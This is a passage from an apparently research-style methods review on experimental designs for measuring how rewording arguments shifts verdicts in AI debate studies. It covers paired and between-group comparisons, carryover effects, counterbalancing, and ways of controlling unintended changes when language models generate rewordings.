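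Rahman and colleagues did not deliberately vary the wording of arguments. Each judge's questions steered the debaters' replies, so the transcripts could all differ. But there were fewer than four debates per claim on average, and two debates about the same claim could differ in evidence, emphasis and the judge's questions as well as in phrasing. Readers therefore can't use the transcripts to measure how much rewording alone changed the verdicts.

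Carro and colleagues came closer to using fixed texts. Their debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, wrote up to 100 words per turn for three turns, and the judges only read the finished debate. The researchers divided the 507 judges among five conditions. The 16-point gain in accuracy from debate comes from one condition, which had 92 people. The researchers describe the experiment as between-subject, but they measured this gain by comparing each person's answers before and after the debate. Nineteen people went from wrong to right, and four did the reverse.

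The same data show that comparing groups can give much weaker evidence than comparing the same judges before and after. After the session, 57.61% of the 92 debate judges were right, against 48.75% of the 80 people who had heard a single adviser. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly −6 to +24 percentage points. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that debate helped these judges, but the two groups' final answers alone don't show whether it helped more than an adviser did.

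Carro and colleagues varied the order of the arguments but not their wording. They produced every debate in two forms, with the two sides' arguments swapped within each round, to keep position from favouring either side. The 92 judges were also spread over as many as 100 questions, or about one per question, which is far too few to compare two forms of the same debate.

To measure a verdict shift with a study like theirs, the experimenters would first have to fix a transcript and write a second version in which one debater makes the same points in different words. People who aren't judges in the main experiment could check that the two versions mean the same thing. The experimenters would then randomly assign judges to one version or the other and keep everything else the same, including the order of the speeches. In an interactive format like Rahman and colleagues', they would have to drop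 the judge's questions, because otherwise the two transcripts would diverge after the first question.

The experimenters would also have to record which debater won and compare that across versions of the same debate. Both studies measure how often the judge was right, and that accuracy can stay the same even when wording changes who wins. Suppose a phrase adds five percentage points to the share of judges who side with whichever debater uses it. If the honest debater uses it in half the debates and the dishonest one in the other half, accuracy rises by five points in the first half and falls by five in the second, so the average doesn't change.

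The main drawback of this design would be the number of judges it needs. If Carro and colleagues had split their 92 debate judges into two groups of 46, they could have reliably detected only shifts of about 27 percentage points or more. Assigning all 507 judges to one pair of versions would have lowered that threshold to about 12 points. The rewritten speeches in Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment moved verdicts by only 8.6 points, and changing a single phrase would probably move them less.

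### Persuasion experiments

Researchers who study persuasion routinely assign people at random to different messages. Of their recent experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) comes closest to a rewording test. Each participant was given one political issue, rated their attitude to it from 0 to 100, and then either read a fixed message from a language model or talked with one. The researchers also randomised which model was used, whether it used participants' personal data, and which of eight rhetorical strategies it followed. Participants then answered the attitude questions again.

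Two people given the same issue could read texts written with different strategies, and neither would see the other's. However, a model that follows a different strategy can bring up different facts and reasons, so the argument can change along with the wording. People also give a rating rather than a verdict. Asking for the rating twice removes some of the problems caused by people using the scale differently, since a person who habitually gives high numbers will do so both times. A debate experiment could similarly ask for a verdict before and after the debate, but some judges may stick to an answer because they have already given it, which would make the effect of wording look smaller than it is.

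*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) was smaller, with four groups of 50. Participants either read paragraphs written in advance or discussed the topic live, and their partner was either a person or an AI model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), four preregistered experiments assigned people to converse with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral subject. The neutral conversations serve as a control for how much attitudes change after a conversation that was not meant to change them. Together, the studies measure the effects of who is arguing and in what format, but neither compared different wordings of the same argument.

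None of these persuasion experiments used debate judges. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a method for generating arguments from explicit choices about structure, topic and order, may already provide the materials for a closer test. Its developers have so far scored the arguments with machine judges, and they call for controlled experiments in which people report their beliefs before and after reading. They also want to separate persuasiveness, the effect an argument has on a reader, from quality, the reader's opinion of the text. A rewording experiment needs the same separation because judges may prefer the style of version 2 and still give the verdict they would have given to version 1.

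## Experiments that show each judge several versions

In a within-subject design, each judge sees two or more versions of the same argument. This takes fewer judges than giving two wordings to separate groups, which requires thousands and can't show how many verdicts flip. For versions 1 and 2 of the caffeine objection, a random half of the judges would read version 1 first and the rest version 2 first, with unrelated arguments in between. Each judge gives a verdict on both versions, so the experimenters can fill in all four cells of the table of changed answers.

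List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, illustrates the gain with six dealers from his field experiment on the sports card market. Men and women approached the same dealers and asked the price of the same item. Women faced prices $1.67 higher on average when only each dealer's first offer was counted, and $10 higher when both offers were counted. The complete data also show that three dealers asked more of the woman, one asked less and two asked the same.

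### The shift cannot exceed the flip rate

Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if judge *i* answers "yes" to version 1 and 0 if the answer is "no", and let *y*ᵢ be the same for version 2. The difference *y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ is 1 for a judge who moves from "no" to "yes", −1 for one who moves the other way, and 0 for one who gives the same answer twice. With *n* judges,

verdict shift = (1/*n*) × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ), and flip rate = (1/*n*) × Σ|*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ|.

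The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|verdict shift| ≤ flip rate.

A flip rate of 0.03 therefore rules out a shift larger than 0.03 in the answers those judges gave.

### How many judges a paired comparison takes

Judges who give the same answer twice contribute nothing to the difference between the two totals, so most of the sampling error comes from the ones who change. If *f* is the flip rate and *s* the verdict shift, the variance of *y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ is *f* − *s*². For small shifts *s*² hardly matters, and leaving it out gives a slightly cautious formula for the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before:

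*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* / *s*².

Suppose ten judges in 100 change from "no" to "yes" and five change from "yes" to "no". The flip rate is 0.15, the shift is 0.05, and

*n* = 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.0025 ≈ 470.

A comparison of separate groups needs about 3,120 judges to detect a move from 50% to 55%, or 6.6 times as many. That fits the literature List cites, in which a between-subject design sometimes needs four to eight times as many people. The saving depends on the flip rate, which the experimenters have to guess or estimate in a pilot:

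| Flip rate | Judges for a shift of 0.05 | Judges for a shift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 310 | 1,960 |
| 0.15 | 470 | 2,940 |
| 0.30 | 940 | 5,880 |
| 0.50 | 1,570 | 9,800 |
| Separate groups, near 50% "yes" | 3,120 | 19,600 |

Two coin tosses would produce a flip rate of 0.50. At that rate, a person's first answer doesn't help predict the second. The paired design then needs fewer people than separate groups only because each person answers twice, and the total number of answers is the same.

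All these figures assume that judges answer the second version as they would have if they had never seen the first.

### What the first reading does to the second

List calls this assumption causal transience. It is one of three assumptions that a within-subject design adds, and List considers it typically the hardest to satisfy. The other two are that everyone stays for every round and that answers don't drift over time. A violation of causal transience is called a carryover effect, which can arise in several ways when the two texts are rewordings of each other.

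The judge may remember answering "yes" to an earlier version and answer "yes" again without weighing the argument. A judge who reconsiders and has doubts may still stick with "yes" to avoid looking erratic. Both effects make the measured shift too small.

If judges guess that the experiment is about phrasing, the effect on their verdicts is harder to predict. Some will treat the task as a test of careful reading and make their answers match, while others will assume that the experimenters expect a difference and supply one. Psychologists call these responses to a study's presumed purpose "demand effects."

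Fatigue is a simpler problem. Tired judges read later arguments less carefully regardless of wording, so experimenters can deal with it by varying the order of the arguments.

Seeing both versions can also draw attention to whatever differs between them. In a 2005 experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy, which List describes, people judged a car salesman who lied about a car's condition. The lie cost the buyer $250 in one scenario and $1,000 in the other. Fifty people read both scenarios and another 50 read only one. Among those who read only one, 36% called the $250 lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read both. The $250 lie apparently seemed less bad next to the $1,000 one. But the groups were small. Even if all 50 single-scenario readers had judged the $250 lie, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap would run from about 1 to 35 points.

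Gneezy's scenarios differ in substance, so the experiment resembles a meaning-changing edit. A judge who reads "excludes their scores" and later "includes their scores" is more likely to notice the word that matters than a judge who reads only one of the sentences. With a meaning-preserving edit, the comparison helps the judge see that the meaning is the same. In both cases, showing judges the two versions together probably makes them look more discerning than they are. List similarly finds that across the economics literature, people usually behave more rationally when they see both conditions.

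### Direct comparisons of the two designs

Political scientists have tested whether carryover is large enough to matter by randomly assigning people to different designs. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six such studies and found that asking people twice tended to give the same results as asking once, with much better precision. They calculated that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 1,000 people with a single measurement and between 200 and 600 with two. But only one of the six studies, with 900 people, was a within-subject experiment in which people answered two wordings. In others, people answered the same question before and after receiving some information.

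In a much larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments in each of three samples of US adults, with 13,163 people in total. They randomly assigned each person to take two of the experiments with a single measurement and four with repeated measurements. Repeated measurement biased the estimated effects toward zero, shrinking them by a median of 20.1% across the 18 comparisons. It also cut the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, by a median of 49.4%, almost as much as quadrupling the sample would. The published version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* (2026), also reports consistent shrinkage.

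Three of the six experiments showed people two forms of a question, and one of these comes close to a rewording test. It measured support for public spending described as either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The effects below are differences in average support on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard errors are for samples of equal size.

| Sample | Effect, one wording per person | Effect, both wordings per person | Change in effect | Standard errors |
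|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmeriSpeak | 0.202 | 0.159 | −21.3% | 0.018 and 0.009 |
| Prolific | 0.165 | 0.110 | −33.1% | 0.016 and 0.007 |
| Lucid | 0.169 | 0.135 | −20.0% | 0.018 and 0.008 |

The shrinkage is statistically significant at the 5% level in the AmeriSpeak and Prolific samples and just short of it in Lucid. The other two experiments changed the substance of the question. One asked about affirmative action for women or for racial minorities, and the other about a methadone clinic two miles or a quarter of a mile away. Over all nine within-subject comparisons, the median shrinkage was 17.3%, but the pooled estimate of 14.9% is not significant (p = 0.153). The pooled estimate is lowered by one result from the Prolific sample, where the effect of the clinic's distance was 76.5% *larger* when people answered both forms. Without that comparison, the pooled shrinkage is 22.7% and clearly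 significant, but dropping a result after seeing it is a weak basis for a conclusion.

Shrinkage of a fifth matters little if the aim is only to find out whether wording has an effect. A true shift of 0.05 would then appear as 0.04, and with a flip rate of 0.15 the experimenters would need about 735 judges to detect it, still less than a quarter of 3,120. Shrinkage matters more when the aim is to estimate the size of the shift. Jordan and colleagues simulated an effect of 0.2 with their typical shrinkage and gain in precision. With about 400 observations, the average error of the estimate was 0.079 with one measurement and 0.052 with two. With about 1,600, the errors were practically equal, at 0.040 and 0.041, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Comparing the shift with a debate protocol's tolerance requires an estimate of its size, and shrinkage is dangerous there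 because it can make an unstable judge look stable.

Some evidence suggests that memory causes the shrinkage. In the three experiments that asked the same question before and after an intervention, Jordan and colleagues also asked people whether their view had changed. Answers changed 30.1% of the time, and people correctly reported only 39.1% of those changes. For half of those changes, they said their view had stayed about the same. The effect shrank by 53.8% among observations where people judged correctly whether their view had changed, and by only 2.0% among the rest. Jordan and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because the intervention influences whose answers change and therefore who finds the question about change easy to answer.

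Their results give less support to the usual remedy of putting more questions between the two measurements. They varied the gap from zero to about twenty short survey items, and the shrinkage grew very slightly as the gap widened. Most people finished the whole survey in five to ten minutes, so a gap of days could have a different effect.

Applying the 20% figure to debate judges would be risky. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" bring different things to mind, so a person can reasonably answer differently when asked about each. But two wordings of the caffeine objection describe the same fact, so a judge who recognises this has a much stronger reason to repeat the first verdict.

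### Balancing versions, positions and speakers

When position might matter, experimenters counterbalance the study so that each version appears equally often in every position. Two versions require only two orders. Four versions can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, but a Latin square uses only four of them, one for each group of judges. A Latin square is a grid in which every version occurs once in each row and once in each column.

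Suppose the experimenters have four arguments, each in four versions: the original, one with synonyms, one with its clauses reordered and one with a meaning-changing edit. They randomly assign judges to four groups:

| | Argument 1 | Argument 2 | Argument 3 | Argument 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Original | Synonyms | Changed meaning | Reordered |
| Group 2 | Synonyms | Reordered | Original | Changed meaning |
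| Group 3 | Reordered | Changed meaning | Synonyms | Original |
| Group 4 | Changed meaning | Original | Reordered | Synonyms |

Each judge sees every argument once and every kind of version once. With four groups of 100 judges, all 400 people judge one original and one version with synonyms. A lenient group or an unusually convincing argument raises the totals for all four kinds of version equally.

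For any single argument, this is still a comparison of separate groups, with 100 judges per version and no flips to count.

If the judges read the arguments from left to right, each kind of version appears once in every serial position, which spreads the effects of fatigue evenly. In this square, each kind of version also comes immediately after every other kind exactly once. Many Latin squares lack this property. If each row moved the previous row along by one place, the version with synonyms would immediately follow the original in three groups out of four, and any effect of having just read the original would mostly influence verdicts on the synonym version. The square that List prints as an example has the balanced order.

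Argument 1 would still always come first, when judges are freshest. Giving each judge the arguments in a separate random order solves this, but neighbouring versions are then balanced only on average.

Debates need one more precaution, because a judge may favour whoever speaks first or last. The experimenters can split each of the four groups in two and swap the speaking order for one half, making eight groups. They have to record the verdict by the debater's identity, not position. If speaking last raised a debater's chance of winning by six percentage points, and the debater with the reworded argument always spoke last while the one with the original always spoke first, the experimenters would mistake those six points for an effect of wording. Swapping the order gives both versions the advantage equally often, so it cancels out.

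Averaging over both speaking orders cancels the advantage of speaking last only if that advantage is the same for both wordings. A phrase might win votes when it closes a debate but have no effect earlier. The average would then show half of the phrase's closing effect, so the experimenters should also report the verdict shift separately for each speaking order. Swapping the order is easiest when the debaters write each round without seeing the other's speech, because a rebuttal makes little sense before the speech it answers.

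### Carryover that differs by order

When each judge reads two versions of the same argument, counterbalancing the order removes carryover effects only if they are equal in both orders. Suppose tiredness makes judges say "yes" three percentage points more often to the second text, whichever version it is. If the true probabilities of a "yes" are 0.50 for one version and 0.60 for the other, the second answers give 0.53 and 0.63, so the shift between versions is 0.10 in both the first and second answers.

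Now suppose instead that a fifth of judges repeat their first answer regardless of what they read second. The ones who read version 1 first pull the later total for version 2 down, and those who read version 2 first pull the later total for version 1 up:

| | "Yes" to version 1 | "Yes" to version 2 | Verdict shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Second answers | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
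| All answers | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

The estimate is still a fifth too small even though the orders are perfectly balanced. This matches the typical shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues found, but the match does not show that repetition caused the shrinkage in their data. When the wording has a real effect, a habit of repeating answers always produces unequal carryover, because people who start with different versions have different answers to repeat.

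Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, give the general result. Let τ be the true average effect, and let δ be the carryover gap, the average carryover in one order minus the average in the other. The first answers alone estimate τ, the second answers estimate τ + δ, and an average of the two estimates

τ + δ/2.

In the table, τ is 0.10 and δ is −0.04. Balancing the order only halves the error in the second answers. Recruiting more judges makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the remaining error.

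Researchers often test whether the first and second answers give different effects, and combine them if the difference is not significant. Liu and Zhang show why this is unsafe, using the welfare experiment of Clifford and colleagues. On its three-point scale, all the answers together gave an effect of −0.278 (standard error 0.033), close to the −0.289 (standard error 0.070) from the first answers alone. But when Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers in one order only, the test still found no significant difference. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 points, but the test has the same chance of detecting a carryover gap only when the gap reaches 0.34 points. Using the test to decide whether to combine the answers also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 92.4%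 of the time with no carryover gap, and as little as 43.3% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points.

Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers use knowledge of the subject to argue that the gap is small, and report how large it would have to be to overturn the result. If *t* is the combined estimate divided by its standard error, the smallest gap that removes statistical significance is 2 × (1 − 1.96/|*t*|) times the estimate. For a shift of 0.05 from 470 judges with a flip rate of 0.15, *t* is about 2.8, so a gap of 0.03 would remove significance if it inflated the shift.

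Published results were more robust than that. In eight papers, the carryover gap averaged about 35% of the estimated effect, while the gap needed to overturn statistical significance averaged 117%. This supports using within-subject experiments to find the direction of an effect. To show its size, experimenters should separately report the shift in judges' first answers, because those answers form a complete between-subject experiment that later versions can't affect.

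### The repeat baseline

Experimenters can measure the repeat baseline by showing each version twice, in the order A, A, B, B, where A is the original and B is the rewording. Half the judges should get B, B, A, A instead. Neighbouring answers are then equally spaced, and only the middle pair involves a change of wording.

Take a single judge who says "yes" to A with probability *p* and to B with probability *p*′, and suppose that each answer is an independent draw. The judge flips between two readings by answering "yes" then "no" or "no" then "yes", so the flip rates are:

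- between A and A: 2*p*(1 − *p*)
- between B and B: 2*p*′(1 − *p*′)
- between A and B: *p*(1 − *p*′) + *p*′(1 − *p*) = *p* + *p*′ − 2*pp*′

The average of the two repeat flip rates is *p* − *p*² + *p*′ − *p*′². Subtracting it from the flip rate between versions leaves

*p*² + *p*′² − 2*pp*′ = (*p* − *p*′)².

The excess is zero when the wording makes no difference to the judge and positive whenever it makes one.

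Repeating only the original is cheaper, but it gives a misleading answer. The excess is then

*p* + *p*′ − 2*pp*′ − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = (*p*′ − *p*)(1 − 2*p*),

which is zero at *p* = 0.5 however much the rewording changes the judge's answers, and can be negative:

| *p* | *p*′ | Flips, A to A | Flips, B to B | Flips, A to B | Excess over both repeats | Excess over A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
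| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

In the second row, the rewording turns an undecided judge into one who says "yes" nine times in ten. The flip rate stays at 0.50 because random answers to A differ from any later answer half the time. The change shows up only as a drop in flips between repeated answers to B.

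These probabilities describe a single judge, so the share of "yes" answers in a pool of judges can't replace them. Half the pool may say "yes" because every judge is undecided, which gives a repeat flip rate of 0.50, or because half the judges are certain of "yes" and the other half of "no", which gives a rate of zero. When judges differ, the excess is the average of (*p* − *p*′)² over all of them, so opposite movements don't cancel. If half the judges go from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other half from 0.6 to 0.4, the verdict shift is zero but the excess is 0.04.

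The excess is poor at detecting small effects because it scales with the square of the shift. A shift of 0.05 in every judge produces an excess of 0.0025. With undecided judges, detecting that excess would take hundreds of thousands of people, while detecting the shift itself would take about 1,570.

Independence is a realistic assumption for a machine judge that starts each reading with no record of earlier ones. People's readings are not independent, because they remember earlier ones, and they probably recognise identical text most often. Suppose the wording has no effect, with *p* and *p*′ both 0.5, but judges recognise an exact repeat 60% of the time and a reworded argument 20% of the time, and copy their earlier answer whenever they do. The flip rate then falls from 0.50 to 0.20 for repeats, but only to 0.40 between versions. The experimenters would wrongly attribute the excess of 0.20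 to the wording, when memory caused it. If judges always copied their first answer, there would be no flips at all, and the experiment would miss a real effect of wording.

A longer delay should weaken memory, but List points out that it also gives people time to drop out and their circumstances time to change. In one of his examples, customers of a delivery service paid about €16 per tonne to offset carbon emissions. In a survey ten to eleven months later, the average stated willingness to pay was €200. The second figure was hypothetical, so the comparison mixes the effect of time with the effect of not having to pay. Privacy rules also prevented the researcher from matching each person's two answers, which is necessary for counting flips. Diaz and Rossiter (2026), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, warn more generally that the promised gains in precision assume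 the design does not reduce the sample.

### Many arguments and a few delayed repeats

List advises using a within-subject design whenever participants won't notice it, as with the card dealers, who saw too many customers for one more to stand out. Judges who read the same caffeine objection twice in five minutes will probably notice. A mixed design avoids most of this problem by giving each judge one version of many arguments and returning to only a few of them later.

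For example, 400 judges could each read ten arguments, five in the original wording and five reworded, with the assignment and order randomised. A week later, each would judge six new arguments and four old ones, two in the same wording as before and two in the other wording. The same-wording repeats should include equal numbers of originals and rewordings, so that the baseline covers both.

The first session yields 4,000 verdicts from people who have seen only one wording of each argument. That is enough to detect an average shift of about 0.044 over the ten arguments, but a shift on any single argument would have to be about 0.14 to be detected. The second session yields up to 800 repeats with the same wording and 800 with a changed wording. If flip rates are around 0.2, the experimenters can measure the difference between the two rates to within about 0.04. These figures are calculated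 as if the answers were independent, and a proper analysis would account for each judge giving several.

Every first reading comes before any repeat, so neither memory of an argument nor dropout between sessions can affect the estimated verdict shift, though both can distort the flip rates. Judges will recognise identical repeats more easily than reworded ones, even after a week. It would help to ask them at the end which arguments they remember, and to vary the delay in a pilot to see whether the repeat flip rate levels off.

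The mixed design suits experimenters who want to measure the average shift and get some idea of how many judges change their minds, but it needs a supply of comparable arguments. Separate groups remain the safest choice for measuring the shift on one particular argument precisely, if the experimenters can recruit enough judges. When judges are scarce and the question is only whether a wording helps or hurts, it is better to show every judge both versions, provided the experimenters also publish the result from the first answers.

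## Producing edited arguments with language models

A study of twenty arguments with sixteen rewordings of each needs 320 edited texts, so researchers will probably ask a language model to write them. The model can produce thousands of candidates quickly, but it makes changes that nobody requested. The researchers have to find those changes, or correct for them, before they can attribute a shift in verdicts to the wording they meant to test.

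### Building the set

For the caffeine objection, the procedure could look like this, with invented numbers:

1. Choose source arguments from real debates by a rule that ignores how judges respond to rewording.
2. List the facts that every version must keep. In version 1, these are that a third of the caffeine group stopped taking the pills, that they stopped before the exam, and that the analysis excludes their scores.
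3. Ask four models for 20 candidates each at three intended sizes: replacing a word or two, replacing about a third of the words, and rebuilding the sentence. This gives 240 candidates.
4. Have a different model check that each candidate means the same as the original.
5. Ask people to confirm that the correct verdict is unchanged.
6. Record each survivor's length, hedging and reading level, along with its measured edit size.
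7. Draw the final versions at random from the survivors, and publish them before collecting any verdict.

The instructions in step 3 should specify which changes are allowed. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of machine judges, uses a shortening prompt that allows the rewriting model to remove only redundancy and filler. It also sets limits on length and word overlap that depend on the kind of edit. The wording of a single prompt can affect every candidate in the same way, so *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) uses five differently worded prompts for each kind of rewriting.

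The check in step 4 has to run in both directions, because two texts mean the same only if each implies the other:

| Candidate | Does the original imply it? | Does it imply the original? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A third of the caffeine group quit the pills before the exam, and the analysis leaves out their scores." | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| "A third of the caffeine group stopped taking the pills, and the analysis excludes their scores." | Yes | No | Reject: omits when they stopped |
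| "Side effects led a third of the caffeine group to stop taking the pills before the exam, and the analysis excludes their scores." | No | Yes | Reject: adds a reason |
| "A third of the caffeine group stopped taking the pills before the exam, and the analysis includes their scores." | No | No | Use only as a meaning-changing edit |

A candidate can pass both checks and still be more forceful than the original. For example, "A full third of the caffeine group abandoned the pills before the exam, and the analysis throws out their scores" reports the same facts in a more accusing tone. People need to decide whether the tone should affect the answer to "Does this study have a clear flaw?"

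The checkers, who should not also serve as judges, should see both texts side by side and say whether a careful reader ought to answer the question the same way for each. Experimenters need several checkers because people can disagree about individual edits. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed the meaning of a claim, but they disagreed about which claims it had changed. Experimenters also need to set an agreement threshold in advance, such as the 75% that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* when people labelled edits for a test of machine judges.

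The records from step 6 show which features vary together. If every hedged version is also six words longer than the unhedged ones, the experiment cannot separate hedging from length. Checking for this early leaves time to generate more candidates.

Publishing the set of edited arguments before collecting verdicts stops experimenters from dropping a version because its verdicts look odd. They should also publish how many candidates each filter removed. Chen, Chen and colleagues discarded 24.2% of their items before any person saw them, mostly for exceeding a length limit, and recorded the reasons but not the kind of edit. If a filter removes half of the large edits and few of the small ones, the remaining large edits are unusually tidy, and their verdict shifts may be unusually small.

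### Changes nobody asked for

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when prompted to make minimal edits, the models produced essays with 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the original drafts. When the students revised their own essays, the frequency of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

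Some edits reversed the argument. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A model told to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and deleted "perhaps". If experimenters used that text to test the effect of better grammar, they would also be testing the effects of reversing the comparison and removing the hedge.

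The three models also shifted the essays in a common direction, as measured by software that places texts with similar meanings close together. Averaging over more versions does not cancel out unwanted changes that share a direction.

Shorter texts may be easier to reword without changing their meaning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used a language model to paraphrase passages averaging about 40 or 55 words from records of tasks that AI systems had failed. Human reviewers rated 56 of 60 pairs as equivalent in meaning and the other four as slightly different. The paraphrases were still one or two words longer than the originals on average.

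Lengthening an argument is riskier than paraphrasing it. Chen, Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad scientific claims with harmless filler, and it inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which the evidence did not support. For 31 of 46 padded items, most annotators judged that the strength of the claim had changed. Revising the prompt three times did not solve the problem, but a program that rejected any text containing a phrase from a fixed list reduced the number to five of 46. For the caffeine objection, a similar program could reject any candidate that gains or loses a word such as "clearly", "may" or "apparently", unless hedging is the feature under test.

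### Rewriting twice

Filters catch only the changes that someone thought to look for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a correction that does not require a list of unwanted changes. They developed it to measure how much a single attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, affects the score that a reward model gives. Reward models score a language model's answers during training in place of a person.

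Let *R*(*y*) be the score of text *y*, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be a rewrite of *y* in which the attribute is present (*w* = 1) or absent (*w* = 0). If *y* has the attribute, the obvious estimate of its effect compares the original with one rewrite:

*R*(*y*) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)).

But the rewrite may also have better grammar, and then the difference includes the effect of grammar. RATE has the model rewrite the rewrite to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewrites:

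*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)).

For a text that starts without the attribute, the estimate is *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)). Averaging over many texts gives the effect of the attribute. The model has rewritten both texts in each comparison, so both have the improved grammar, and its effect cancels.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes can vary from one rewrite to the next, but they must follow the same distribution whichever way the model is rewriting. Their effect on the score must also add to the effect of everything else.

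They tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. In one example, the original review scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that started with a vowel again. The score rose by two points because the language model had corrected the typos, so comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, which gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole data set, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as they added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

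On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. The true effect is unknown in these tests, so the artificial tests, where it is known, are stronger evidence for the method.

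### Using the correction with human judges

Reber and colleagues did not test people, but their calculation also applies to a between-subject design if the verdict probability replaces the score. It is less certain that their assumptions also apply.

A model asked to hedge the caffeine objection might write that "roughly a third of the caffeine group appears to have stopped taking the pills". When then asked to remove the hedges, it might write that "a full third of the caffeine group abandoned the pills". The second rewrite is stronger than the original, so comparing the two rewrites exaggerates the effect of hedging. The unwanted change here depends on the direction of the rewrite, which breaks the first assumption. One of the examples that Reber and colleagues print has this problem. A sentence listing some vegetables as "popular choices" became "unpopular choices" after a rewrite for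 negative sentiment, and the rewrite back to positive sentiment contained the phrase "unique and exciting options". Researchers therefore need to check the meaning of each rewrite against both the original and the other rewrite.

The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful for verdicts, because a share of judges can't exceed 100%. Suppose 60% of judges see a flaw in a roughly written objection without hedges and 50% see it with hedges, but polishing the text raises these shares to 90% and 88%. Hedging then lowers the share by ten points in rough text and two in polished text. RATE compares only texts that a model has polished, so it would estimate the effect at two points. That estimate is right for an AI debater that always writes polished text but too small for a person arguing in rough notes.

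RATE also needs an attribute that a model can both add and remove, so it can't be used to study replacing words with synonyms, which has no opposite. Experimenters could instead have the model lightly copy-edit the original and use the result as the comparison text. It would then have at least some of the same polishing as the reworded text.

The uncorrected comparison is still useful because it measures the whole effect of putting an argument through a language model. If a debater can gain five points by having its speech polished, judges' verdicts depend on presentation, even though the experimenters can't tell which feature was responsible. An experiment could detect a five-point shift in either comparison with three groups of about 1,560 judges each, one reading the original, one the rewrite, and one the rewrite of the rewrite.

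### Isolating one feature across many texts

Experimenters can also let the unwanted features vary and adjust for them statistically. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, do this with texts that a language model has generated or copied word for word. In their main example, they test whether a military background makes voters warmer towards a political candidate. Biographies that mention military service also differ in length, education and family details, so simply comparing the ratings would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of military service.

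Their method uses an open model's internal numerical representation of a text. For Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, it takes the 4,096 numbers attached to the text's last token (a word or piece of a word). A neural network compresses these numbers into a summary that it uses to predict readers' responses, with separate predictions for texts with and without the feature. A second model uses the summary to estimate how likely each text is to have the feature. The method then combines the two sets of predictions to estimate how much responses would change on average if the feature changed and all the other features that influence readers stayed the same.

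This average effect is identified, meaning that enough data would reveal it, under six assumptions:

- A reader's response depends only on the text that reader received.
- The researchers assign prompts, and therefore texts, at random.
- The text alone determines whether the feature is present, so readers don't disagree about it.
- The text also determines the other influential features, which are far fewer than the details of the text.
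- The feature and the other influential features are separable, so that one could change while the others stayed fixed.
- The model always produces the same text from the same internal representation.

Separability is the most demanding assumption. Imai and Nakamura simulated a study with 4,000 generated biographies and a known true effect. When separability held, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When they defined the feature and a confounding topic by mostly the same words, their method failed, as did the older methods they compared it with.

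They also reanalysed 5,291 real ratings of candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. A military background raised the rating by an estimated 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7 points. An effect of 45.7 points is implausible on that scale, but the comparison doesn't show that 4.9 is correct, because the true effect is unknown.

In methods of this kind, the representation can encode the feature itself, a known danger described in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026). Adjusting for the representation then leaves no comparable texts without the feature. Imai and Nakamura avoid adjusting for the full representation and fit their summary only to predict responses. They also recommend checking whether the second model is almost certain which texts have the feature, because such certainty is a warning sign that separability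 has failed.

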